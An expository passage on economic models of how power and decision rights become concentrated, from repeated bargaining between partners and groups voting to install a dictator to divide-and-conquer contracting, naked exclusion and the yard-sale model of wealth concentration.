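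The insurance problem involves more conflict, because any income one partner gains, the other loses. Each would claim to be as poor as possible if doing so had no later consequences, so a pair who met only once could not insure each other. Carrasco and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations for each level of patience and measured how much of the benefit went to the better-off partner. On average, inequality grew faster in the insurance problem than in the other problem. It also grew faster when the partners were less patient, because impatient partners need larger changes in weight to keep them honest.

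### The link to immiseration

Economists who study insurance found a similar pattern decades earlier and called it *immiseration*. In *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information* (1990), Thomas and Worrall analysed a long-term contract between an insurer and a person whose income the insurer cannot observe. To stop him from claiming to be poor every year, the contract gives him more now when he reports a low income but promises him less later. Carrasco and Fuchs write that his consumption eventually falls to zero. They credit Atkeson and Lucas with a similar result for a whole economy, in which incomes grow more unequal until almost everyone is poor.

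Reporting a low income is like claiming an extreme favourite, because in both cases a person gets more now and accepts a worse position later. But in Thomas and Worrall's model only one side has private information, and the relative weight is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. When both sides have private information, the relative weight rises on average. Carrasco and Fuchs also point out that the insured person's prospects keep getting worse, whereas a partner's prospects stop getting worse once he has lost all his influence.

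Immiseration doesn't happen in every insurance model. In Wang's 1995 model, people's fortunes keep varying in the long run. One explanation was that Wang did not let consumption fall below zero. Carrasco and colleagues disagree, because their model also limits how badly off anyone can be and still produces a dictator. They attribute the difference to Wang's rule that people can hand over only what they have earned. Under that rule, a dictator who can't see the other partner's income could take all of it only if that partner reported it truthfully. The partner has no reason to do so, and therefore keeps something in this model.

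### What happens when partners can leave

So far neither partner could leave. *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, a working paper by Caro Burnett and Carrasco, gives each partner an outside option, which is what a party gets by refusing a deal or leaving an arrangement. The option has a fixed value, and a partner may take it at any time, even after hearing the other's claim. Each partner would rather leave than live under the other's sole control. The model also assumes that favourites are independent from month to month, that preferences are symmetric around the centre of the scale, and, for the main proofs, that the partners are patient.

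The contract must now always promise each partner at least as much as he could get by leaving. Suppose leaving is as bad for Ada or Ben as losing 0.3 a month on average. In the simplified boiler contract, neither partner's weight can then fall below about 33%, since (2/3) × 0.67² is about 0.3. Caro Burnett and Carrasco show that a partner whose weight has reached such a limit can always regain some influence, because otherwise the two could no longer trade present for future influence.

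When both partners can leave, power therefore keeps shifting between them. In the long run, every division of power between the two limits remains possible, and who was stronger at the start does not affect how likely each one is. One partner may still always have more power. If Ada lost only 0.1 a month by leaving and Ben lost 0.3, her weight would vary between about 61% and 67%.

The right to leave protects the future influence of a partner at the limit, but it also reduces his influence over the current decision. Even if he has strong wishes this month, he cannot trade future influence to get his way, because he would rather leave than accept less of it.

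Caro Burnett and Carrasco also claim that the option to leave keeps the pair at least a fixed distance from efficiency, however patient they are. This looks doubtful for partners who start well away from the limits. Suppose Ada and Ben start with equal weights, and a loss next month matters 99.9% as much as one this month. Even a month in which Ada claimed 1 and Ben claimed 0 would then move her weight by less than 0.04 percentage points, so the limits would hardly matter over the period the partners cared about. Caro Burnett and Carrasco state in their proof that the efficiency loss does not shrink as patience grows, but they do not derive it.

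Caro Burnett and Carrasco conclude that if only one partner can leave, that partner eventually becomes dictator. Suppose Ben can leave and Ada cannot. His weight can't fall below 33%, but hers can fall to zero. The weights keep moving, and the only extreme they can reach is the one where Ben has all the weight. This happens even if Ben never threatens to leave.

The proof of this result has a gap. The conclusion that Ben's relative weight must converge rests on a theorem about quantities that rise on average, but Carrasco and colleagues later pointed out that this theorem requires an upper limit on the relative weight. There is no such limit when one partner's weight can fall to zero, so they used a different argument in their own paper. The ruler changes only rarely in their model, which also suggests a weaker result, in which Ben holds nearly all the influence for very long periods but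 occasionally loses some of it. Both results favour the partner who can leave, but his control is permanent only under the stronger one.

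## Groups that vote to hand over their own authority

The partners who shared a boiler signed one contract that fixed how their influence would shift in every later month, but most groups can change their rules as they go. The flat owners, for example, can vote on a new roof and also on who will decide about roofs in future.

### Why a majority might put one member in charge

Anesi and Buisseret (2023), in *Collective Screening*, study a group that bargains repeatedly with an outsider, such as a union facing an employer or a cooperative facing a supplier. Each period the group makes one joint offer, which the outsider accepts or refuses. Only the outsider knows what accepting would cost him. (The paper calls the members "principals" and the outsider "the agent", although the outsider doesn't act for them.)

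The paper's first example has five members and two periods. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose the flat owners want a builder to do repairs this year and next year. The work costs him either 20 or 60 per owner, with equal probability, and his cost is the same in both years. All owners pay the same price. This year's repairs are worth 70 each to Ada and Ben, 95 to Carl, and 130 each to Dora and Emil. Next year, each owner will value the repairs at 68 or 132 with equal probability, independently of the others. Everyone, including the builder, values a gain next year half as much as the same gain now.

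Next year is the last, so the builder will accept any price that covers his cost. If the owners know his cost by then, they will all want to offer that amount, and each will gain 60 on average. If they don't know it, they will disagree. An owner who values the repairs at 132 will want to offer 60, which the builder is sure to accept, while an owner who values them at 68 will prefer to offer 20 and hope that his cost is that low. When the cost is unknown, an owner can expect to gain 48 if she decides alone, 43 under majority rule, and 40 if somebody else decides alone.

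A cheap builder would refuse an offer of 20 this year. If he accepted, the owners would know his cost and offer only 20 next year. If he refused, they would think he was expensive and offer 60 next year, which would earn him a profit of 40. He values that profit at 20 today, so he accepts only if this year's price is at least 40. So the owners choose between offering 40, which only a cheap builder accepts, and 60, which either kind accepts. They learn his cost only if they offer 40. The table shows what each owner can expect over the two years.

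| | Ada and Ben (each) | Carl | Dora and Emil (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of this year's repairs | 70 | 95 | 130 |
| Majority rule, offer of 40 | 45 | 57.5 | 75 |
| Majority rule, offer of 60 | 31.5 | 56.5 | 91.5 |
| Carl decides alone, offer of 60 | 30 | 59 | 90 |

Under majority rule, Ada, Ben and Carl outvote the other two and offer 40. Carl would rather offer 60 if only this year mattered. He votes for 40 because his neighbours may outvote him next year, and the group will have nothing to disagree about if everyone knows the builder's cost. If he could decide alone next year, he would need this protection less, so he would offer 60 now.

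Dora and Emil therefore propose to put Carl in charge for both years. They gain 15 each, Carl gains 1.5, and together they have three votes. Ada and Ben lose 15 each. Dora and Emil would do slightly better if Carl voted for 60 under majority rule, but he would have no reason to keep a promise to do so when the vote came. Making him sole decider changes what he wants to do. Anesi and Buisseret prove that every member in their model is more inclined to test the outsider with a low offer when that member is not the sole decider.

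A group votes to hand its authority to one member when three conditions hold. First, some members who cannot get their way under the current rule badly want a deal now. Second, another member prefers to make a risky low offer under the current rule, but would be willing to make the safe offer if he controlled later offers. Third, these members together have enough votes to change the rule.

Dora and Emil would each get 92 if they took control jointly and tossed a coin whenever they disagreed. Anesi and Buisseret suggest that members like Ada and Ben may support joint control once they see that the outsider will get the high offer anyway. But if the only choice were between joint control and majority rule, Ada, Ben and Carl would all choose majority rule. In this example, joint control can win only if the owners vote in a favourable order.

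### How repetition leaves one member in charge

In the two-period example, the group can change its rule only once. Anesi and Buisseret then extend the model to infinitely many periods and any number of members. At the start of each period, the members learn how much they value a deal and may use the rule they inherited to adopt a new one. The outsider's cost also has a fixed chance of changing each period, so the members always have more to learn and disagree about. Whatever rule the group starts with, it ends up with a dictator with probability 1. The paper's definition of a dictator includes anyone who has a veto and always makes the first proposal, because she too gets the offer she wants.

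Suppose Dora and Emil have taken joint control. Each year there is some chance that Emil will badly want a deal while Dora is in Carl's earlier position, so this eventually happens. Emil then agrees to let Dora decide alone, and she never has to give this power back because only her vote now counts. If the yearly chance were 5%, the probability that the two still shared power after 50 years would be about 8%.

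Requiring unanimity doesn't prevent a group from handing over its authority. Suppose the five owners need a unanimous vote, and everyone except Carl values this year's repairs at 130. Carl can hold out for the low offer. If the others put him in charge, he makes the high offer and all five expect to be better off, so nobody objects. Under majority rule, by contrast, the deal among the other three owners hurt Ada and Ben.

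The proof requires members who care much more about the present than about the future. In the boiler example, patience only delayed the point at which one partner became dictator, but Anesi and Buisseret's theorem does not cover patient groups. Anesi and Buisseret also assume that a deal is worth having even when the outsider's cost is at its highest. If a deal were sometimes not worth having, learning the cost could create disagreement instead of removing it, although they show that their result about low offers still holds if such cases are rare enough. Finally, members cannot pay each other in the model. If they could, Dora and Emil could have bought Carl's vote for this year's offer for little money.

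Anesi and Buisseret connect their theorem to the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that organisations always drift towards control by fewer and fewer people. Economists have usually explained centralisation by its advantages, such as better coordination or better use of expertise. In this model, members give up power to get a deal today. This is a possible mechanism for Michels's law, but Anesi and Buisseret do not test it on any real organisation.

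### Which rules survive a vote on themselves

A group may replace majority rule even without an outsider to bargain with. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, considers voters who want only to get their way as often as possible. When someone proposes a new rule, each person votes by comparing how often she would get her way under the new rule and the current one. The current rule determines whether the proposal passes. Gafni calls a rule *self-maintaining* if no proposal to replace it can pass.

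Gafni proves that only dictatorship is self-maintaining under the following assumptions:

- There are at least three voters, and every question has a yes-or-no answer.
- On each question, every voter is equally likely to favour yes or no, independently of the others.
- A voter who would do equally well under both rules may vote either way, and the current rule must survive however such voters vote. Gafni calls this *worst-case tie-breaking*.
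- Both the current rule and the proposed one are *simple games*. This means that additional yes votes never turn a yes into a no, that a unanimous yes passes, and that a unanimous no fails.

The five owners can get from majority rule to a dictatorship in three steps. The table shows how often each owner gets their way at each stage.

| Rule | Ada | Ben | Carl | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
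| Majority of all five | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Majority of Ada, Ben and Carl | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| A yes from Ada or Ben is enough | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ada decides alone | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ada, Ben and Carl all gain by turning themselves into a committee that decides for the house, and they have the three votes needed to do it. Someone then proposes that a yes from either Ada or Ben should be enough to pass anything. Ada would win some questions on which Ben and Carl used to outvote her, but lose others on which Ben alone says yes. These effects cancel out, and the same is true for Ben, so both are indifferent and may vote for the change. Their two votes are enough to pass it. Ada can then propose that she decide alone, and pass this with only her own yes.

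Gafni's general proof uses the same idea as the second step. Gafni takes a group with just enough support to pass a motion and picks two of its members. The proof then adds one case in which a motion can pass without the first member and one in which it can pass without the second. Each of the two gains from one case and loses from the other, while the rest of the group gains from both. If the two don't resist, the change passes. This construction fails only when every group with just enough support consists of one person. If several people can then pass motions alone, any of them could make herself dictator, as Ada did.

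The theorem identifies the only rule that is sure to last, but Gafni, unlike Anesi and Buisseret, does not prove that a group must eventually reach it. The result also depends on which rules people may propose. If they may consider only weighted votes, in which a motion needs more than half of the total weight, at least one other rule survives. It gives one member a veto and lets her pass a motion with the support of any other member. Even this rule is close to a dictatorship, since among five voters she gets her way about 97% of the time and each of the others about 53%.

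### Rules that treat everyone alike

Ada, Ben and Carl could take over because the rules could name them. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) excludes such rules by considering only those that specify how many votes a change needs, whoever casts them. In this model, a rule is *self-stable* if voters would not replace it with a rule requiring a different number of votes. If all voters have the same probability of favouring change on future questions and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule.

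Even if every owner favours change only 1% of the time, each prefers majority rule to a higher voting threshold, because whenever the owners split three to two, any given owner is more likely to be among the three than among the two.

Simple majority may lose this advantage when people differ in how often they favour change. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five voters favour change half the time, the fourth favours it 3/8 of the time and the fifth 3/16 of the time. If the rule requires three votes, the first three voters will lower the requirement to two. But two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the other two voters raise it back to three. No requirement is stable, so the group keeps changing its rule, but nobody becomes a dictator because every available rule gives all five voters the same formal power.

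Gafni confirms that if each voter is equally likely to favour change, independently of the others, and voters keep the current rule when indifferent, simple majority is the only stable rule that treats everyone alike. Simple majority is less secure when voters can have any expectations. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carl expect three equally likely questions, with Dora and Emil opposed to all three and Ada, Ben and Carl each opposed to a different one...

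Ada, Ben and Carl each favour two of the three proposals, but under majority rule every proposal would fail by three votes to two. They would therefore use their three votes to lower the number of votes needed to pass a proposal to two, and all three proposals would pass.

### Other expectations and a separate amendment rule

The second step on the way to Ada's dictatorship needed the votes of two people who gained nothing from it. Gafni therefore also considers voters who keep the current rule whenever they are indifferent. This assumption may be more realistic in the short run, while worst-case tie-breaking suits long periods in which ties may eventually go either way. With voters who keep the current rule when indifferent, three kinds of simple game stay in place whatever future questions the voters jointly expect: dictatorship, majority rule within a committee of three, and rules under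 which one member has a veto and needs the support of one other person from a fixed list. The last two stay in place because certain pairs can settle any question when they agree, and no new rule can make both members of such a pair better off, so one of them always votes against it. Majority rule among all five owners can still be replaced, because the committee of three gains from replacing it.

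Gafni gets the opposite result by choosing expectations that suit the current rule. Suppose all the owners expect to vote only on the roof, which Ada, Ben and Carl want and Dora and Emil do not. Only Dora and Emil would gain from a rule that blocks the roof, and they lack the votes to introduce one. Every weighted majority rule can survive if the voters' expectations suit it.

People may also share power because they want good decisions. In an extension of the model, Gafni supposes that members of a ruling committee divide some spoils among themselves, but everyone benefits when the committee makes the right choice. If each person judges correctly 60% of the time and the spoils have a weight of 0.6 in people's preferences, a dictatorship, a small committee and a committee of 217 are all stable. If the weight of the spoils rises to 0.9, no large committee is stable. Better individual judgement,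 which Gafni mentions could come from AI advice, also favours smaller committees.

A group can also protect its ordinary rule by making it harder to change. Barbera and Jackson show that simple majority is always self-stable in their model if amending it takes a unanimous vote. A two-thirds requirement may not be enough. In one of their examples, eleven of sixteen voters favour change almost every time, and they have enough votes to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority. Gafni finds that a unanimity requirement protects simple majority even against rules that favour named people, whatever questions the voters jointly expect, if the number of voters is odd and they keep the current rule when indifferent. But Gafni warns that whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers under the ordinary rule may be able to make the amendment rule meaningless.

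### Fear of the next step

In Gafni's basic model, voters consider only the next rule. But Ada, Ben and Carl might hesitate to form their committee if they expected it to end in a dictatorship. Suppose each thinks they have a one-in-three chance of becoming the dictator. Each would then expect to get their way 66.7% of the time under the dictatorship, slightly less often than the 68.75% under majority rule. If they care mainly about the final rule, they should refuse to form the committee.

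Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) develop a general theory of this kind of caution in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. One of their examples is an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy if reform stopped there, but it would give the middle class the power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. A patient elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

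Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite gets 5 a year under absolute monarchy, 8 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy, and that democracy would follow one year after a reform to constitutional monarchy. If the elite values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now, keeping absolute monarchy is worth 50 to it and reform is worth 26. The elite prefers reform only if it values next year's gains at less than half of this year's.

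In this theory, people with the power to change an arrangement may keep it even when they would prefer another, if they expect that other one to give way to something they like less. Such foresight can keep power concentrated, as in the example, where it protects an absolute ruler.

Gafni computed which weighted majority rules survive among three, four or five far-sighted voters who are equally likely to favour either answer. There are 1,683 weighted majority rules for five voters. If voters look only one step ahead and keep the current rule when indifferent, 80 survive, and foresight adds another 86. One of the added rules gives Emil two votes and everyone else one, and requires four of the six votes to pass a motion. Emil gets his way about 81% of the time and the others 62.5% each, and these percentages add up to more than under any of the original 80 rules. Among three voters, foresight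 adds no rules.

A rule that requires four of the five owners to agree is also stable under Gafni's definitions. Each owner then gets their way 62.5% of the time, and all five would do better under simple majority. But simple majority would let any three of them form a committee, and the other two would then get their way only 50% of the time. Since no owner can be sure of a place on the committee, the owners may keep the stricter rule.

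Looking ahead doesn't stop members from replacing simple majority rule. Ada, Ben and Carl gain by forming their committee. If indifferent members keep the current rule, the committee will last, so the three have no reason to fear a further change.

People may vote to hand over authority even when they foresee the consequences, because they give less weight to later losses. The members in Anesi and Buisseret's model understand what their votes will lead to. When Dora and Emil put Carl in charge, each gains 25 this year and loses 20 next year, but they count that loss as only 10 today.

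## One buyer who signs up many people separately

A buyer who approaches people one at a time may get all of them to sign away their authority on terms they would all reject if they decided together. This can happen if each signature makes refusing less attractive to the people who haven't signed yet.

*Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003 working paper; journal version 2006) models one buyer who offers contracts to several people. (The paper calls the buyer "the principal" and the people "agents".) A person's outside option is better when more people are still free, meaning not under contract. The buyer can still get people to sign when Genicot and Ray rule out coordination failure, in which people sign only because each expects the others to.

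### A company and three owners

Suppose Carl, Dora and Emil each own a flat and share a caretaker. A management company offers each of them a permanent contract that lets it make every decision about their flat, including how to cast the flat's vote. An owner who signs leaves the caretaker arrangement and receives a yearly payment. Not signing is worth 10 a year to each owner if nobody signs, 6 if one other owner signs, and 1 if both others sign. Each contract is worth 7 a year to the company before it pays the owner.

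The three owners together have 30 a year if nobody signs, while three contracts are worth only 21 to the company, so it could never pay them enough to win their joint consent. Instead it approaches Carl, then Dora, then Emil, once each. We can find the lowest offers they accept by starting with Emil and working backward.

If Carl and Dora have signed, Emil gets 1 by refusing, so he accepts 1.

Dora decides after Carl has signed. She and Emil would each get 6 if both refused. But Emil's contract is worth 7 to the company, so if Dora refused, it would pay him 6 or slightly more to sign. Dora would then be left alone with 1, so she accepts 1 too.

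Carl is in a better position. If he refuses, Dora will also hold out for 10, because she knows that if she refused too, Emil would want 10 and the company would not pay it. Once Dora signed, Emil would cost 6, so the company would be paying 16 for two contracts worth 14. It would give up instead, and Carl would keep his 10, so he won't sign for less.

The company therefore pays 10, 1 and 1. The table also shows what happens if each contract is worth 9 to the company.

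| | Carl | Dora | Emil | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| All sign, contracts worth 7 each | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| All sign, contracts worth 9 each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 27 |

A company that values the contracts more pays less for them. If each contract is worth 9 to the company, it could still afford the 16 for Dora and Emil after Carl refused. Carl would then be the only owner who hadn't signed and would have just 1, so he accepts 1 at the start. If each contract is worth 5, the company could not afford to pay Emil 6 after Dora refused, so Dora would demand 6. The three signatures would then cost 17 and be worth 15, so the company would not buy them.

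If all three sign, the company holds three of the house's five votes. That makes it a dictator over the roof and the boiler as well, although Ada and Ben have signed nothing.

The example meets the model's main conditions. There is one buyer, the outside option falls from 10 to 6 to 1 as people sign, and no owner signs out of a mistaken fear about the others. If the buyer also cannot return to someone who has refused, Genicot and Ray find a single equilibrium with two phases. The buyer first makes good offers to a group of people at the same time. It then approaches the rest one by one, with offers that drop abruptly to nearly the lowest outside option.

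In the example, Carl is the only person in the first phase. In a larger group, several people may receive good offers, and the terms vary. If the company offered Carl 10, Dora 6 and Emil 1 at the same time, Carl would accept regardless of what the others did. Dora, knowing this, would also accept, and so would Emil. The later offers need not fall exactly to the minimum, because someone who refuses may benefit for a while from the presence of others who have not yet signed.

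### Holding out for a time

If the buyer can return to people who have refused, there are many equilibria. In some, people can refuse the buyer's offers for a time, but Genicot and Ray prove that they always give in after a finite delay. The longest possible delay grows without limit as people become more patient. Even so, their average payoff, which counts later years for less, stays below what they would get if everyone remained free forever, and the gap does not shrink to zero.

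A longer delay does not necessarily help patient people, because they also care more about what comes after it. Suppose the owners stay free for five years at 10 a year and then receive 1 a year for ever. If each year matters 90% as much to them as the one before, this is worth a steady 4.7 a year. If each year matters 99% as much and they stay free for fifty years, it is worth a steady 4.6. In *Principal-Agent Relationships*, a list of his papers with summaries, Ray describes the buyer's arrival as an "invasion" and says people cannot both resist it and keep their best payoff.

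### Contracts that shut out a rival

Competition lawyers had argued for decades about a similar problem, in which a monopolist asks its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives examples from court records. The aluminium producer Alcoa had electricity companies promise not to supply its rivals, and a newspaper, the Lorain Journal, refused advertisements from businesses that dealt with its competitor.

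Director and Levi argued in 1956 that a seller could not profitably use such promises to keep out a competitor. Suppose a monopoly price costs each customer 14 and earns the seller 10 per customer. The customer loses more than the seller gains because some worthwhile purchases no longer happen. A customer who could otherwise buy from a cheaper rival would want at least 14 for the promise, but the seller would pay at most 10. On this view, any profitable exclusive contract must have some other benefit.

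The argument depends on one free customer being enough to attract the rival. Rasmusen and colleagues suppose that the rival must reach a certain size before it can produce cheaply. In their example with 100 customers, the rival stays out if at least 90 sign. A customer who expects 90 others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the rival will stay out anyway. But if everyone expects everyone else to refuse, refusing is best. Everyone signing and everyone refusing are therefore both equilibria, and the customers may end up in the worse one, where all sign, purely because they cannot coordinate.

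The seller would lose money by paying customers to leave the good equilibrium, since 90 signatures at 14 each would cost 1,260 and the monopoly is worth only 1,000. But if it asks the customers publicly, one after another, it doesn't need to pay for 90 signatures.

Suppose first that ten customers have already refused. The seller now needs every remaining customer to sign, so each can demand 14. If 24 customers remain, their signatures cost the seller 336. Exclusion then earns the seller 10 from each of those 24 and from each of the ten who refused, or 340 in all, so it is profitable. It is also profitable if fewer than 24 remain.

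Now suppose that only nine customers have refused and nobody has signed yet. The seller can still succeed if one more refuses. It pays 14 to each of the next 66 customers, for a total of 924. It then needs only 24 more signatures, and one more refusal would no longer save the rival, so the rest sign for nothing. Because the seller earns 1,000, more than it spends, it will carry out the plan whenever it can still succeed after at least one more refusal.

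At the start, the seller can succeed even if ten customers refuse. The first customer knows that if he refuses, the seller can still lose nine more and succeed. He gains nothing by refusing and signs for a token payment, as does everyone after him. The 100 customers lose 1,400 between them, and the seller gains 1,000 at almost no cost.

Segal and Whinston corrected the two main results of Rasmusen and colleagues in a 2000 comment. They distinguished exclusion that relies on customers' failure to coordinate from exclusion that works even when customers coordinate well, because the seller offers some of them better terms than others. The second kind, often called *divide and conquer*, is closer to what Genicot and Ray's buyer does. In their reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the improvements and stressed that using exclusive contracts to shut out a rival inefficiently is normally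 too expensive, and is profitable only under limited conditions, including one on the scale at which firms must operate.

### Exclusion in the laboratory

Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the theory of naked exclusion in an experiment where participants played a seller and two buyers. The seller offered payments for exclusive contracts, and the buyers accepted or refused. When the seller had to offer both buyers the same payment, the game resembled a stag hunt (Landeo and Spier 2007, an earlier version of the paper). In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Similarly, both buyers do best if both refuse, but a buyer who refuses alone gives up the payment without getting any competition.

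When the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely, and sellers made more generous offers. Talking was less effective against exclusion when the seller could offer the buyers different terms. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more frequent than under equal terms, and sellers responded to the buyers' conversations with more divide-and-conquer offers. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since talking helps buyers agree to refuse but can't stop one of them from accepting a payment that is better for him than joint refusal.

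The experiment also compared payments chosen by sellers with payments fixed in advance by the researchers. When buyers could talk, exclusion was more common if the seller chose the payments. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) found the same effect in a version with a fourth participant, who played the rival. The rival had no decisions to make, but letting it communicate with the buyers helped the buyers coordinate on refusing.

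In another experiment with the main title *Naked Exclusion*, Boone, Müller and Suetens found that sellers often excluded a more efficient rival. The ability to discriminate between buyers raised the exclusion rate only when the seller could make its offers one after another and in secret, and it did not significantly reduce what the seller paid. Buyers were more likely to accept larger payments.

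The two teams' results on secrecy differ. Landeo and Spier (2008), in the working-paper version of their study, report that secret offers weakened the seller's power to exclude profitably. This fits the management company example, since Dora accepts 1 only because she knows that Carl has signed. Boone and colleagues combined secrecy with sequential offers, so the sequence may account for the rise in exclusion they saw. The experiments support divide and conquer as a real bargaining tactic. However, Landeo and Spier could not test the example of the hundred customers, where each person signs because one refusal makes no difference, since their experiment had only two buyers.

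### Refusing one deal and losing others

In the models so far, refusing to sign hurts a person because other people have signed. A powerful party can also make refusing harmful by threatening the person's dealings with somebody else. Basu's *One Kind of Power* (1986) describes this with a landlord, a labourer and a merchant. Basu has also argued that a contract may be harmless alone but harmful when many people sign similar ones.

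In an invented version, the labourer has 10 a year if he works his own plot and buys from the village shop, but only 4 if he cannot use the shop. The landlord offers him a job that would leave him with 6. If only the two of them were involved, he would refuse. But the landlord spends far more at the shop than the labourer does, and he warns the shopkeeper that he will shop elsewhere if the shopkeeper serves anyone who has turned him down. The labourer must now choose between 6 and 4, so he accepts the job.

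If the landlord could only refuse to deal with the labourer, the labourer could never end up with less than the 10 he would have if the landlord did not exist. The threat involving the shopkeeper removes this guarantee. Each deal is still voluntary in the sense used here, because the labourer prefers the job to being shut out of the shop, and the shopkeeper prefers the landlord's custom to the labourer's.

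The landlord's threat to the shopkeeper may not be credible. If the labourer refuses and the shopkeeper serves him anyway, the landlord has to carry out the threat by shopping elsewhere, which is inconvenient and gains him nothing that day. He may still do so to protect his reputation if he expects to use the same threat on other labourers. Otherwise, the shopkeeper has no reason to believe him.

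*The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* (Akerlof, 1976) describes another way to make such threats believable. In its model of caste, anyone who breaks the rules becomes an outcast, and so does anyone who trades with an outcast. A shopkeeper therefore refuses to serve a rule-breaker to protect his own trade, whatever he thinks of the rules. The rules can survive even if everybody privately dislikes them, because each person expects the others to enforce them. They lose their force if enough people break them at once that they can trade among themselves.

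The caste model does not require a central buyer, so it explains obedience better than it explains the concentration of power. In Basu's case, the landlord both designs the threat and benefits from it. He could use the threat to obtain decision rights from people who would have been better off if he had never arrived.

### What stops the buyer

The most direct defence is to stop one person's signature from affecting another's outside option. If staying free were worth 10 to each owner no matter how many others had signed, the company would have to pay 10 for every contract. That is more than any contract is worth to it, so nobody would sign. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) supports this more generally. It considers equilibria in which people respond only to the current situation and do not fail to coordinate. If outside options don't depend on what others do, all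 such equilibria are efficient, even if people affect each other in the meantime. If outside options do depend on what others do, every such equilibrium may be inefficient.

This could mean keeping the caretaker's price the same however many owners share him. For the 100 customers, it could mean a rival that can start with only a few of them.

A binding agreement among the owners also works in the example. If no owner may sign without the consent of the other two, the company must offer all three at least 10, which costs more than the contracts are worth. A non-binding promise would not work, because the company can pay Carl slightly more than 10 to break it. Dora and Emil could also pay Carl to refuse. Together they lose 18 a year if he signs, while the company earns only 9 after paying him, so they can outbid it if they reach an agreement in time.

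Binding agreements do not solve every such problem. According to Ray's summary of a 2007 paper with Hyndman, permanent agreements that can change only with every signatory's consent lead to efficient outcomes when a group's choices don't affect outsiders. With three players, a general efficiency result holds even when outsiders are affected. With four, in some cases every equilibrium of the kind they study is inefficient, wherever the players start.

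Competition between buyers also protects the owners. Suppose two companies want the contracts, and each contract is worth 7 to either of them. Once Carl has signed, they bid the price of Dora's and Emil's contracts up to 7. Whichever company paid Carl 10 cannot recover its loss, so neither makes the first offer. Genicot and Ray's result therefore depends on having a single buyer from the start, and their model does not explain why there is only one. In the model of Rasmusen and colleagues, the rival seller arrives after the customers have signed, too late to make a counter-offer.

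Contracts that depend on other people's acceptance can help either side. If every contract took effect only when all three owners had signed, any owner could keep all of them free by refusing. Each would want 10 to sign, and the company would give up. But if the company writes the conditions, it can promise each owner slightly more than 10 if nobody else signs, slightly more than 6 if one other person does, and slightly more than 1 if both do. Signing is then better for each owner whatever the others choose, so all three sign and the company pays little more than 3 in total.

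Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, finds that a buyer can reach an efficient outcome if its trade with each person may depend on what the others say. The buyer threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest possible punishment. In the example, the company could charge each owner 9 a year to be left alone, and arrange to take over the other two flats if one owner refused. All three owners would pay, and would keep their caretaker and their votes. The result is efficient because the four parties together still have 30, but the company takes 27 of it.

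Courts may also be unable to enforce conditions of this kind. *Contractual Chains* (2024) studies networks in which people make contracts in pairs and no contract may refer to another. One justification for this restriction is that a court enforcing a contract between two people doesn't see what others have signed. The paper examines whether some fixed set of contracting rules could always allow an efficient equilibrium under this restriction. Even if such rules exist, they would show only that people can reach a good outcome through separate contracts. The hundred customers could also have reached a good equilibrium when the seller approached them all at once.

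## How fair trades can concentrate wealth and control

Buying other people's decision rights takes money, and most models of such purchases start with a buyer who already has it. Ordinary trade can make someone rich enough to do this even when everyone starts with equal wealth and no one cheats. Luck alone can cause this, and so can differences in foresight or patience.

### Luck in the yard-sale model

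People at a yard sale rarely know exactly what things are worth, so one side of each purchase does a little better than the other. In 2002 the physicist Anirban Chakraborti simulated an economy in which trades contain such pricing mistakes. The science writer Brian Hayes named it the *yard-sale model*. In each round, two randomly chosen people bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin flip.

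Suppose Carl has 100 and makes a series of even-odds bets with much richer people, staking 20% of his current wealth each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so his average wealth stays at 100 after any number of bets. But one win and one loss leave him with 96, in either order. If he wins first, he rises to 120 and then loses 24, and if he loses first, he falls to 80 and then wins back only 16.

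| Bets | Carl's wealth if he wins half of them | Average over all outcomes | Chance that he has more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 100 | 38% |
| 50 | 36 | 100 | 24% |
| 100 | 13 | 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 7% |

A few very lucky runs keep the average at 100. If Carl wins 60 bets out of 100, for example, he ends with about 750. He must win slightly more than 55% of his bets to come out ahead. A smaller stake only slows the decline, so with a stake of 1%, the same typical fall takes about 400 times as many bets.

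*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains how a person in a two-person economy can get trapped near zero wealth. The stakes shrink as either person's wealth nears zero, which makes recovery hard. Yet neither has a reason to avoid trading with the other, since both risk the same amount at even odds. In an older model, the stake was a fraction of the loser's wealth. Hayes pointed out that nobody would then willingly trade with a poorer person, because the richer person would risk more than they could win.

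Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014) prove in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* that, in a very large population trading under the model, the Gini coefficient never falls and tends to 1. The coefficient is 0 when everyone is equally rich and approaches 1 as one person comes to own everything. In *Bounding the approach to oligarchy in a variant of the yard-sale model*, Boghosian (2023) shows that the coefficient also never falls in a modified version of the model, and derives a bound on its approach to 1.

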